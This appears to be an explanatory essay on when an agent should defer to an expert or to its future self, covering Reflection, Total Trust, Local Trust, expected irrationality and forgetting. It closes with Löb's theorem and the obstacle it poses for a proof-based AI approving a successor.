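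But this expert always favours the false alternative. Given a choice between betting 1 at even odds on a or on b, it will pick the wrong world and lose 1. The agent could break even on average by choosing at random. The averaging condition holds here too, as it did for the detective's backwards assistant. New Reflection constrains what the agent thinks of the estimates the expert *would* have without its doubts. It barely constrains what the agent thinks of the expert's actual estimates, which will decide the bet.

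A defender could reply that some experts cannot have this pattern. For example, the correct theory of chance may rule out chances that run opposite to the truth. Dorst and colleagues grant this, but a foolish person's estimates could certainly have the pattern, and a theory of deference should be able to explain why nobody should defer to those estimates.

### Thresholds instead of exact values

Dorst looks for a principle between Reflection and New Reflection by asking why an expert's exact estimate can mislead. Suppose a woman is 50–50 on whether she or Imani is the expert, while Imani is certain that Imani is. If the woman learns that the expert assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to Imani being the expert, she can infer that she herself is the expert, so her probability for Imani drops to zero. The expert's estimate could only have been 0.5 or 1, and experts tend to give higher estimates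 to true claims, so the lower value was evidence against the claim. If she had learned only that the expert's estimate was *at least* 0.5, she would have had no reason to lower hers.

The simplest principle built on this idea is that, given that the expert's probability for A is at least t, the agent's should be at least t. Dorst's Trust principle extends it to conditional probabilities:

P(A | B and F(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t.

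He judges whether a principle is strong enough by what it implies for decisions. A decision is a choice among a finite number of options, each with a definite payoff in each world. If the agent hands the decision over, the expert picks the option whose payoff it estimates to be highest. Payoffs are measured by what the agent wants, which excludes experts with different aims for now. The agent should count as deferring only if, for every such decision, it expects to do at least as well by handing over as by choosing any option itself now.

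Dorst proved that any agent willing to hand over every decision satisfies Trust. He also conjectured the converse, but Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, two of his later co-authors, found a counterexample by computer. It has three worlds and a choice between accepting a gamble and refusing it, which yields nothing.

| World | Agent's probability | Payoff of the gamble | Expert's probabilities for worlds 1, 2 and 3 | Expert's estimate of the gamble |
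|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 29 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −3 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −13 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent's own estimate of the gamble is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so it would refuse, even though the expert will accept in all three worlds. The agent satisfies Trust for every pair of propositions, but that doesn't prevent this disagreement, because propositions are only true or false and the gamble has three different payoffs.

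Dorst and colleagues therefore extend the principle from propositions to all quantities. Total Trust is

E[X | F(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

The gamble violates the principle at t = 0.3. The agent already knows that the expert's estimate is at least 0.3, so conditioning on this leaves the agent's own estimate at −0.26. Applying the principle to −X shows that, given that the expert's estimate is at most t, the agent's is also at most t. A logical inductor's trust in its own later estimates takes a similar form, but with a soft threshold.

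The two halves together do not imply Reflection. An estimate that is both at least 0.8 and at most 0.8 is exactly 0.8, but the two halves constrain different estimates. The first is an average over every case in which the expert says 0.8 or more, and the second is an average over every case in which it says 0.8 or less. The first average can be at least 0.8 and the second at most 0.8 even if the cases in which the expert says exactly 0.8 average to something else.

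### Checking Total Trust in two worlds

The smallest example of a trusted modest expert was already used to show that Reflection can fail when an expert is closer to the truth than the agent in every case. The agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two worlds, a and b. The expert gives probability 0.9 to a if a is actual, and 0.2 to a if b is actual. The expert is modest because, for example, in world a it gives probability 0.1 to being in b, where its estimates are different.

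Any quantity that depends only on which world is actual equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the truth value of a or of b. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number changes both sides of Total Trust in the same way, so we only need to check a and b.

| Supposition | Worlds in which it holds | Agent's resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| F(a) ≥ t, with t up to 0.2 | a and b | 0.5 for a |
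| F(a) ≥ t, with t above 0.2 and up to 0.9 | a only | 1 for a |
| F(b) ≥ t, with t up to 0.1 | a and b | 0.5 for b |
| F(b) ≥ t, with t above 0.1 and up to 0.8 | b only | 1 for b |

The agent's probability is at least t in every row, and higher thresholds are never met. So Total Trust holds, although Reflection fails at 0.9, where the agent becomes certain of a.

The averaging condition also fails here. The agent expects the expert's probability for a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while its own is 0.5. If the expert were a Bayesian agent's later self, this gap would be a reason for the agent to change its probability at once. It gives no such reason here, because the agent would not adopt the expert's probability on learning it. The agent would move to 1 if it learned that the expert's probability was 0.9 and to 0 if it learned that it was 0.2. These outcomes are equally likely, so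 they average to the agent's current 0.5.

### The equivalence theorem

Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible worlds, three conditions are equivalent:

- The agent totally trusts the expert.
- For every decision, the agent expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing now.
- For every quantity, the agent expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own under every strictly proper score (with a mild continuity requirement on the scores).

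The last condition must cover every quantity because accuracy about propositions alone yields only the simplest threshold principle, as Benjamin Levinstein showed in an earlier result. The agent in the three-world example satisfies that principle and expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself about every proposition, on any measure of accuracy. But on a score for the gamble that depends mostly on which side of zero the estimate falls, the agent expects a larger penalty for the expert (1.107) than for itself (1.082).

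Handing over decisions requires Total Trust. Suppose Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that E[X | F(X) ≥ t] is below t, and the choice is between X and a sure payment slightly less than t. If the payment is close enough to t, the expert will take X exactly when F(X) is at least t, and in those cases the agent expects X to be worth less than the payment. The agent would do better to take the payment every time. With the anti-expert, let X be the truth of a and let the sure payment be 0.7. The expert takes X only in world b, where it is worth nothing, so handing over earns 0.35 on average instead of 0.7.

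The other direction is harder. Let S be the payoff from following the expert, which is itself an uncertain quantity, and suppose the agent expects some option to beat it. By the mirror image of Total Trust, there must be a world in which the expert also estimates that this option beats S, since otherwise the agent could not expect it to. Now look through all options and all worlds for the greatest advantage over S that the expert ever estimates. Call that option O and its advantage m, which is above zero. In any world where the expert's estimate of O − S reaches m, the expert must choose O, because any option it preferred would have an even greater advantage. But in those worlds S simply *is* the payoff of O, so the true value of O − S is zero. Hence

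E[O − S | F(O − S) ≥ m] = 0 < m,

and Total Trust fails. (Ties between options need a longer argument.)

A modest expert can choose O and still estimate that O would do better than S, the strategy of following the expert, because it isn't sure that its own choices are the ones S follows. An expert with no such doubts always estimates that its chosen option and S would do equally well.

The link with accuracy follows from treating a score as a collection of tickets for X at different prices. Suppose the agent's estimate of X is e. At any price θ above e, the agent declines to buy, while the expert buys if its estimate F(X) is higher than θ. The agent expects no loss from those purchases exactly when E[X | F(X) > θ] ≥ θ. At a price below e, the agent buys, and it expects no loss from the expert's refusals exactly when E[X | F(X) ≤ θ] ≤ θ. If the agent expects no loss from the expert's choices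 at any price, it expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself under every weighting of the prices. If it expects a loss over some range of prices, it expects the expert to be less accurate on a score that puts most of its weight there. The remaining thresholds in Total Trust follow because e is a weighted average of the agent's estimates of X given that F(X) is above the threshold and given that it is not. Dorst and colleagues give one proof that uses a decomposition of this kind, due to Catrin Campbell-Moore, and another that uses only elementary methods.

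They also connect the theorem to the betting arguments van Fraassen once used. If the agent does not totally trust the estimates it is about to adopt, a bookmaker can offer it one set of bets before the change and another after it that together guarantee a loss. If it does totally trust them, no such pair exists, provided the bookmaker fixes the terms of each bet in advance and does not adjust them to the new estimates.

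These proofs rely on there being only finitely many worlds. The sure payment in the first argument has to fit into a gap between t and the next lower estimate the expert might have, and the second argument requires that a greatest advantage exist. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no such gap or no greatest advantage. Those who proved the theorem do not yet have a good version for that case.

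### What a trusted expert must be like

Total Trust describes how the agent's estimates relate to the expert's. A further theorem of Dorst and colleagues describes what the possible experts themselves must be like. Take every set of estimates that the agent thinks might be the expert's, and call each a candidate. The agent totally trusts the expert exactly when two conditions hold:

- The agent's estimates are a weighted average of the candidates' estimates.
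- Each candidate's estimates are a weighted average of what it would estimate on learning that it was the expert and what the other candidates that it takes seriously actually estimate.

In the two-world example, the candidate in world *a* assigns *a* probability 0.9. If it learned that it was the expert, it would assign *a* probability 1, while the other candidate assigns *a* probability 0.2. Since 0.9 = 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2, the candidate in *a* meets the second condition. The candidate in *b* meets it too, since 0.2 = 7/9 × 0 + 2/9 × 0.9. The agent's own probability for *a*, 0.5, is 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2. The anti-expert fails the second condition because its 0.2 for *a* would have to be an average of 1 and 0.8, which are both larger than 0.2.

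The condition is less obvious with three worlds. Dorst and colleagues compare two experts who both give probability 1/2 to whichever world is actual. If that is world 1 or 3, both experts give 1/4 to each of the other worlds. They differ only in world 2.

| Expert's probabilities in world 2 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Can any agent totally trust this expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 | Yes |
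| Second expert | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 | No |

In world 2 the second expert considers world 1 three times as likely as world 3. Learning that it was the expert would make it certain of world 2, so this could not support that ratio. The other candidates cannot support it either, since neither considers world 1 more than twice as likely as world 3. Suppose a bet pays 5 in world 1, loses 1 in world 2 and loses 10 in world 3. The second expert estimates the bet's value at 1/8 in world 2 and below zero in the other worlds. It would therefore accept the bet only in world 2, where the bet loses 1.

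Total Trust allows each candidate to put any share of the weight on what it would think without its doubts. Reflection is the special case in which each puts all of the weight there or none. Dorst and colleagues apply this to a group of equally able people who each form a hunch and then discover that they disagree. An agent could totally trust the one who in fact reasoned well whether she sticks to her hunch completely or joins the others in a common compromise.

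Total Trust is still incompatible with some kinds of doubt. If a trusted expert is certain of something, it must also be certain that it is certain. Dorst and colleagues leave open whether real evidence or real chances meet this requirement.

### Trust about some questions only

*Local Trust*, the second post in the LessWrong series, points out that people should use the US National Weather Service's forecasts when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but should probably ignore any forecasts it made of Nvidia's share price. Local trust is Total Trust restricted to the quantities on which the agent wants to defer. For each such quantity X and any threshold t, the agent's estimate of X must be at least t given that the expert's is at least t, and at most t given that the expert's is at most t.

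If an expert has no doubts about its own status, trusting it on everything is the same as satisfying Reflection. Trusting it only on some questions is a weaker condition. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, and a forecaster says 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half. When the forecaster says 0.8, it rains 90% of the time, and when the forecaster says 0.2, it rains 10% of the time. The forecaster knows exactly what it has forecast but is underconfident. The table gives the agent's expected profit on a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.

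| Price of the ticket | Agent decides alone | Forecaster decides | Agent hears the forecast and corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

As with the underconfident expert who said 0.7 or 0.3, following this forecaster doesn't make any bet on rain worse, but an agent that copies the forecast unchanged gives up a little money at the extreme prices.

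The trust is local because it fails for bets that also depend on the forecast. Suppose a ticket costs 0.85 and the sale goes ahead only if the forecaster says 0.8. The agent expects to gain 0.05 whenever the sale goes ahead, or 0.025 overall. The forecaster would refuse the ticket because it thinks the ticket is worth only 0.8, so the agent would rather make this decision itself. Van Fraassen's bet also depends on the forecast, since it was off unless the forecast took one exact value. A forecaster who knows its own estimates always values that bet at zero. When trust covers every bet, Total Trust and its mirror image therefore require the agent to value it at zero too, and Reflection follows.

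A forecaster can even be somewhat overconfident and still earn local trust. *Local Trust* describes one such forecaster, Alice, whom the agent expects to have the following record.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

When Alice says exactly 75%, the agent should believe 70%. But when she says 75% *or more*, it rains 75% of the time, because the rare occasions when she is certain raise the average. The overconfident expert who said 90% when the true rate was 80% made no higher forecasts that could raise the average in this way.

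An agent that must decide in advance whether to let Alice handle a ticket costing 0.72 should let her, because she will buy on 40% of days, at an average gain of 0.03. If the agent hears her say 75% and can then choose for itself, it should decline, because the ticket is now worth only 0.70. Local trust justifies handing over the decision before the forecast arrives, but an agent that has already heard the forecast should still use what it knows about the forecaster.

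In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether this makes the agent more of an expert on Alice's calibration than Alice is. The author agreed, since Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own judgement, and added that her actual long-run record matters less than it seems, because the conditions for trust concern only how the agent would respond to her forecasts. Another reader did not see what was local about an example that involves only rain and Alice's forecasts. The reply was that trust about rain constrains only what the agent believes when it learns that her forecast is at least, or at most, some value. It does not directly constrain how the agent responds to other facts about her forecast, including that it is exactly 75%.

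The equivalence between Total Trust and accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so it carries over to experts on a single subject. Dorst and colleagues also show that an agent willing to hand over every decision on some question to an expert must totally trust the expert about that question. They conjecture that the converse holds, but this remains unproved.

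## When should an agent not trust its future self?

An agent usually expects its later self to know more than it does now, but sometimes it has reason to expect worse judgement or lost information. Before sailing past the sirens, Ulysses believes that steering towards their rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe that the rocks offer peace and happiness once he hears the sirens sing. Let X be 1 if steering there is safe and 0 if not. Suppose E[X] is 0.01 and Ulysses is certain that his later expectation, F(X), will be 0.95. Conditioning on something he is already certain of doesn't change his expectation, so E[X | F(X) = 0.95] is still 0.01. Reflection requires it to be 0.95, which would give him no reason to have himself tied to the mast.

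*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) says that most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of cases like this. The derivation of Reflection for a Bayesian assumed that the agent knows its present probabilities and is certain that its later self will start from them and condition on true evidence. Each counterexample violates at least one of these assumptions.

### Expected irrationality

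In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take LSQ tomorrow should not be 99% confident today that they can fly. Briggs explains that the drug could break the derivation in either of two ways. It might make the later self overrate its evidence and so fail to condition. Or it might give the later self false evidence, which the later self then conditions on correctly.

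The fault an agent expects in its future self can be much smaller. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) describes a magician, Persi, who is going to report how a fair coin landed. The agent is 90% certain that Persi knows, but Persi is so persuasive that the agent will become certain of whatever he reports, even if he is guessing. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knew and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. So the agent's current probability for heads, given that its later probability will be 1, should be 0.95.

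### Forgetting

In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner and expects that she will later forget this and remember only that she has spaghetti for 10% of her dinners. Let X be 1 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti and 0 otherwise. She now estimates X at, say, 0.99, and she is sure that her later estimate, F(X), will be 0.1. She therefore expects the later estimate to have a Brier score of 0.99 × 0.9² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.802, against 0.0099 for her present one, so the later estimate fails even the one-score dominance condition.

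Yet the later self's judgement is sound. Someone who gives spaghetti a 10% probability for each forgotten dinner is perfectly calibrated, but she has less evidence than she had when she ate.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, therefore separates deference to someone's information from deference to her judgement. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% probability but doesn't know that the agent has been secretly seeding the clouds. The agent may trust completely in how she weighs evidence and still not adopt her 5%. It should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru, and proposes that an agent treat its future self as one:

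E[X | F = G] = G[X | K].

Here G is one set of estimates the later self might have, and K is the evidence the agent has now but the later self will lack. In the spaghetti case, K is what the woman now sees and tastes. Suppose her later self would give K a probability of 0.99 if the dinner was spaghetti and 0.001 if it was something else. Her later self's probability for spaghetti is 10% without K, so given K it is 0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 0.99, which agrees with her present estimate.

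Others had suggested that Reflection should not apply when an agent expects to lose information. Elga objects that the later opinion still matters. If the forecaster had given a 60% chance of rain instead of 5%, the agent who seeded the clouds should be more confident of rain.

An agent can lose information without forgetting anything that happened. *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection* (Arntzenius, 2016) presents five puzzles for Reflection, and Briggs retells one about a traveller to Shangri-La. A fair coin decides whether he goes by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, the monks who escort him will replace his memories with memories of the mountains. If he goes by the mountains, he is certain of his route while he travels, but on arrival he will give the mountains a probability of only 1/2, because he will no longer be able to tell his genuine memories from implanted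 ones.

Losing track of time has a similar effect. In another of Elga's examples, a passenger without a watch is 50% confident that a train will come, and is sure that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes, her confidence has fallen to 40%. This would be reasonable if, before taking the train's absence into account, she gave a probability of 1/3 to the hour having passed. The probability that a train is still on its way would then be 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability that no train is coming would be 1/2, so her confidence in the train would be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 40%. She can foresee this drop at the start, but she shouldn't lower her confidence then. Elga's principle therefore needs a further amendment, which also gives the later self the correct time. Given that exactly 55 minutes have passed, the later self's confidence is 50% again.

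None of this helps Ulysses, who knows before the voyage that the sirens deceive sailors but would presumably steer for the rocks even if someone reminded him of it during the song. Elga's principle applies only where the agent defers completely to the later judgement, which Elga thinks is rarely reasonable. He would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

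### Not knowing what one believes

Van Fraassen cites another of Christensen's examples, in which someone is 95% confident that they hold no belief with more than 90% confidence. That belief is itself held with more than 90% confidence, so they are wrong about themselves. Van Fraassen places such people outside the scope of his argument, but milder failures of self-knowledge are common. A student may be unsure whether the probability she now assigns to failing an exam is 0.3 or 0.9, because she is making plans for next term but also lying awake at night.

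In the derivation of Reflection, the later self learns some Bᵢ and adopts the agent's present estimate of X given Bᵢ. An agent that doesn't know this estimate can't tell which Bᵢ would lead to F(X) = t. Bronfman fills the gap with self-trust in place of perfect access. To see how this could work, let C(X | Bᵢ) be the agent's present estimate of X given Bᵢ, treated as a quantity that the agent may be unsure of. A simple assumption of self-trust is then

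E[X | Bᵢ and C(X | Bᵢ) = t] = t, for every Bᵢ and every t.

An agent has self-trust if, supposing that its estimate of X is t, it expects X to be t. If the later self conditions on true evidence, Reflection then follows by averaging over the Bᵢ, as in the original derivation. Perfect access guarantees self-trust, because the agent then gives positive probability only to the true value of C(X | Bᵢ). Self-trust is the weaker assumption, since an agent can trust its estimates without knowing exactly what they are.

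Self-trust is still a real assumption. If the student thinks that an estimate of 0.9 would come from nerves, and that her chance of failing is 0.3 either way, she does not trust her present self. Her later self will have the same problem if it starts from the same estimates. This simple form of self-trust also can't cover every claim about the agent's own estimates. If it did, the contradiction that arose with Bob and Carol would arise again for an agent that is unsure of those estimates, because such an agent is a modest expert about itself.

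### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen accepts none of these cases as a reason to weaken Reflection. He points out that an agent can expect to be overconfident or underconfident, or to meet unrepresentative evidence, without violating the principle. The agent violates it only when it foresees an error in a definite direction. For forgotten meals, he suggests that the later self should have an opinion about how often it ate something but none about any particular day. This avoids the conflict, but someone who knows that 10% of her dinners were spaghetti seems to have a good reason to bet at those odds on a day she has forgotten.

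He replies to the Ulysses cases with a dilemma. Either the agent will be able to manage its opinions at the later time or it will not.

Van Fraassen imagines a scientist, not a materialist, whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism. The scientist will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks he should say that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. Merely predicting his conversion would be like answering a marriage proposal by saying that one intends to marry and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. People who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains make a similar adjustment when the condition gets worse, waiting for stronger pain before they predict rain. The scientist may likewise come to feel drawn to materialism without treating that feeling as his considered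 opinion.

If an agent will not be in control later, what it says at that time will not, on van Fraassen's view, express its opinions, just as talking in one's sleep or repeating a torturer's words does not. Reflection concerns the opinions an agent will have, so it does not apply when the agent will have none. The same is true of Ulysses if the Sirens' song is strong enough to take away his control.

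This defence explains why it sounds wrong to say "I could reason properly tomorrow, but I won't." Van Fraassen compares such statements to Moore's paradox, in which a statement like "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will" may be true, but nobody can coherently believe it of themselves.

The defence works less well for Elga's example of Bob, who expects to be drunk by midnight and confident that he can drive safely. Bob will still hold conversations and form views, so his confidence is hardly like talking in his sleep. He also can't promise to correct for it, because the drink will impair his ability to do so. Van Fraassen calls Maher's version of the case unrealistic, since nobody is certain that ten drinks will make them overconfident rather than gloomy. But Reflection applies to each possible future estimate separately. Even if Bob thinks he may end up gloomy, he should not give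 himself a 99% chance of driving safely on the supposition that he will be drunk and 99% confident of it.

Van Fraassen admits that his defence does not clearly stop a slippery slope to other cases, and that people may expect to give in to irrationality, just as they may expect to cheat on their taxes against their own principles. He regards this as human and normally permissible, but still counts the resulting opinions as incoherent. But it is hard to see what is wrong with Bob's opinions this afternoon. If he hands over his car keys, he rightly acts on the estimate that Reflection forbids.

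The second half of the dilemma also involves a judgement about soundness. Richard Jeffrey had proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the agent regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen wanted to avoid revising the principle in this way, but an agent that disowns a later opinion because the sirens caused it is nearly applying Jeffrey's restriction. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* grants that Reflection does not apply to imperfect agents as a principle about whose opinions have authority, and instead defends it as a constraint on how people avow beliefs. This may preserve the connection with Moore's paradox, but an agent deciding whether to adopt tomorrow's estimate still needs to know how accurate that estimate is likely to be.

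### Correcting for expected errors

Briggs offers a formula for agents who can't be certain that their later selves will condition on true evidence:

E[X | F(X) = t] = t − Dₜ.

Dₜ is the amount by which the agent expects t to exceed the estimate its later evidence supports, given that F(X) = t. For Persi's audience, Dₜ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. For the spaghetti-eater, it is 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89, and subtracting this from 0.1 gives her present estimate of 0.99.

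The drug case shows what determines the size of the correction. Briggs supposes that if God descended from the clouds and announced that the agent can fly, this evidence would justify a probability of 0.99 that the agent can fly. The announcement has a probability of 0.001, and on any other evidence the probability of flying is also 0.001. The drug, LSQ, would make the agent believe the announcement had happened whether or not it had. The table adds some probabilities for taking the drug, assuming that taking it is independent of the announcement.

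| Probability of taking LSQ | Dₜ for t = 0.99 | Probability of being able to fly, given that F(X) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.494 | 0.496 |
| 0.0001 | 0.090 | 0.900 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of having taken the drug halves the agent's trust in its later estimate about flying, because good evidence for flying is just as rare. The same chance would hardly matter if the estimate were about something ordinary.

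Briggs's formula follows from the laws of probability, so it holds for every coherent agent for whom its terms are defined. Dₜ is another way of writing t − E[X | F(X) = t], the bracketed term in the averaging condition. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should trust its later self. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, and like the theorem it breaks a difficult judgement into parts that may be easier to estimate.

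The old betting argument for Reflection is that an agent who violates it can be led into a certain loss. Suppose a bookmaker pays the agent 0.01 for a ticket that pays 1 if the agent can fly. Tomorrow, when the drug LSQ has convinced the agent that it can fly, the agent buys the ticket back for 0.99 and has lost 0.98. Christensen replies that one person's beliefs at different times need not fit together any more than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences without some consistency over time. Briggs instead faults the change in belief that the drug causes. An agent that foresees this change only suspects that it will be incoherent, which Briggs calls self-doubt and which can be entirely reasonable. The agent could prevent the loss by raising today's estimate to 0.99, but it could also lock away its money without coming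 to believe that it can fly.

### False, or conditional?

Reflection is false as a requirement on every agent, because Ulysses, Bob and the spaghetti-eater all violate it without making a mistake. But none of these cases is a counterexample to a conditional version that applies only to agents who regard their later selves as better informed and sound.

The principle still has substantive consequences under this condition, as an example from Luc Bovens shows. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Bovens took this as another counterexample to Reflection, because expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs thinks Reflection applies here, since the scientist expects to condition on true evidence.

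Suppose an agent gives her hypothesis a probability of 0.95 but thinks it 90% likely that properly weighed evidence will bring her down to 0.01. Even if she becomes certain of the hypothesis in the remaining 10% of cases, her expected later probability is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. To keep regarding her later self as sound, she must either lower her present probability or decide that her evidence makes the drop to 0.01 less likely than 90%.

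### Independent grounds

A future self's claim to be thinking clearly is no reason to trust its judgment. Ulysses would probably make that claim under the sirens' spell, and he would also make it if he had discovered that the rocks were safe, so the claim doesn't help us tell the two cases apart.

Independent grounds must not depend on the later estimate, and they must be able to count against the later self as well as for it. A record of past revisions qualifies if the agent can check them against outcomes settled in some other way. The agent counting sevens, for example, could run its program on digits of π that others have already published. Knowledge of how the later estimate will be produced also qualifies. The agent knows that tomorrow's estimate will use 600 more digits, and Bob knows that alcohol impairs drivers. Roush's *Second Guessing* develops a framework for using such evidence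 about one's own reliability, which requires neither perfect knowledge of one's beliefs nor unconditional respect for one's own judgement.

Elga adds that an agent should set aside its own reasoning about the disputed question when it assesses an adviser. Suppose two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races disagree about which horse won. If one of them remains 70% confident in her own verdict, she must be 70% confident that she is right and her friend is wrong. After enough disagreements, she would conclude that she was the better judge without checking a single result. An agent makes the same mistake if it grades its later self by agreement with its present opinions, because it will count every change of mind as an error.

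The agent must still use its present judgement to weigh all this evidence. This isn't circular as long as the agent doubts only its later self. Ulysses uses his present judgement to assess his later judgement and concludes that he shouldn't trust it. The difficulty arises when the agent also doubts its present judgement, as someone would if she suspected that she took LSQ this morning. She can set aside her opinion about flying and rely on what she knows about drugs and gravity, provided she has reason to think that LSQ affects nothing else.

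A person can put aside only some of what she believes. Elga observes that she can say what she thinks of Jennifer Lopez setting aside what the tabloids report, but not setting aside the fact that humans have bodies, because too many of her beliefs involve that fact. An agent that set aside all its reasoning would have no way to judge whether that reasoning was sound. It must therefore start with some trust in its present judgement, and the derivation of Reflection extends that trust to the later self without justifying the initial trust. Even a perfect reasoner would need this premise because, as Christensen suggests in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007), it might be unsure that it is perfect.

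## Why can a reasoner not simply assert that its own conclusions are true?

An agent that has to start with some trust in its own judgement might try to state that trust as a belief: whatever I conclude is true. The clearest case is an agent whose conclusions are all mathematical proofs. For each sentence φ, it would assert:

If I prove φ, then φ.

Logical reflection means asserting, for every sentence φ, that if the agent proves φ, then φ is true. These assertions are all true if the agent's axioms are true and its rules of inference are sound. But a consistent agent that can describe its own proofs cannot prove them all.

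In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Christiano explains why an agent would want to assert that its own conclusions are true. He imagines an AI that bases its decisions on a deduction engine, a program that proves mathematical statements. The engine uses energy, and the AI could save some by switching to a program that evaluates statements at random. To see why it shouldn't switch, an AI choosing between two boxes has to believe something like "if the engine concludes that box A is better, then box A is better." This is an instance of logical reflection, and Christiano points out that the engine could never consistently output it. If it did, it would immediately also output that box A is better, whatever was in the boxes.

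One reader objected that the AI needs no such belief, because it can deduce that random evaluation leads to random decisions and that keeping the engine leads to better ones. But for this the AI must estimate how well the engine's decisions will turn out. If it works out each decision in advance, it has already used the energy. Otherwise it knows only that the engine will pick whichever box it proves to be better, which is a reason to keep the engine only if what the engine proves is true.

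### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that a system that proves "if I prove φ, then φ" also proves φ. A system can therefore assert that its proofs of φ are reliable only if it can already prove φ.

Suppose the agent counting sevens asserts, "If I prove that the count is 112, then the count is 112." By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the count is 112 before its program has produced any digits. If it asserts the same about 113, it can prove that too, which contradicts the first result.

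To see why, write □φ for "I prove φ". The argument needs three facts, which hold for any standard system that includes basic arithmetic:

- If the system proves φ, it also proves □φ, because it can check the proof mechanically.
- It proves that its proofs combine: if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- It proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of the system.

The argument also uses a sentence L that amounts to "If this sentence is provable, then φ." The diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that there is such an L and that the system proves it equivalent to □L → φ. Now suppose the system proves □φ → φ.

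1. Suppose □L. By the third fact, □□L.
2. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, the system can also prove □L → φ from L. So □(□L → φ).
3. Combining these two gives □φ.
4. The system has asserted □φ → φ, so φ follows.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof, inside the system, of □L → φ. But that is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
6. By the first fact, it proves □L. From □L and □L → φ, it proves φ.

The argument uses the agent's trust in itself only at step 4. It works whatever φ is about, so the agent can reach conclusions about digits it has never examined.

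If φ is 0 = 1, then "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "I do not prove 0 = 1", which means the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove it. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as the principle that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency.

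Limited computing power alone does not remove the problem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

Weakening the claim to "whatever I prove has probability 1" does not help either. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) studies systems that can describe their own probabilities and that give probability 1 to each sentence they prove. It shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. Suppose a system could prove this, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "I prove S but do not give it probability 1." The system can refute S, so it gives S probability 0 and can prove that it does. It can then prove that it does not prove S, since otherwise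 S would have probability 1. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the system has now proved its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a system can consistently assert a conditional version, that the probability of φ is 1 given that the system proves φ. This looks much like Reflection, with a proof in place of the expert's estimate.

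### Approving a successor

In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this implies for self-modifying agents. They consider agents that act only after proving that the action meets some criterion, such as being safe. Suppose such an agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system.

The successor will take an action only if the system it shares with the first agent proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the first agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. So for every action the successor might take, the first agent must prove that if the system proves the action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

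The first agent could avoid the obstacle by working out in advance everything its successor will do. But agents usually build a better reasoner because they can't do this. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which requires a theory of trust to allow for a successor whose actions the first agent cannot predict. Trust must then rest on more abstract facts about how the successor reasons.

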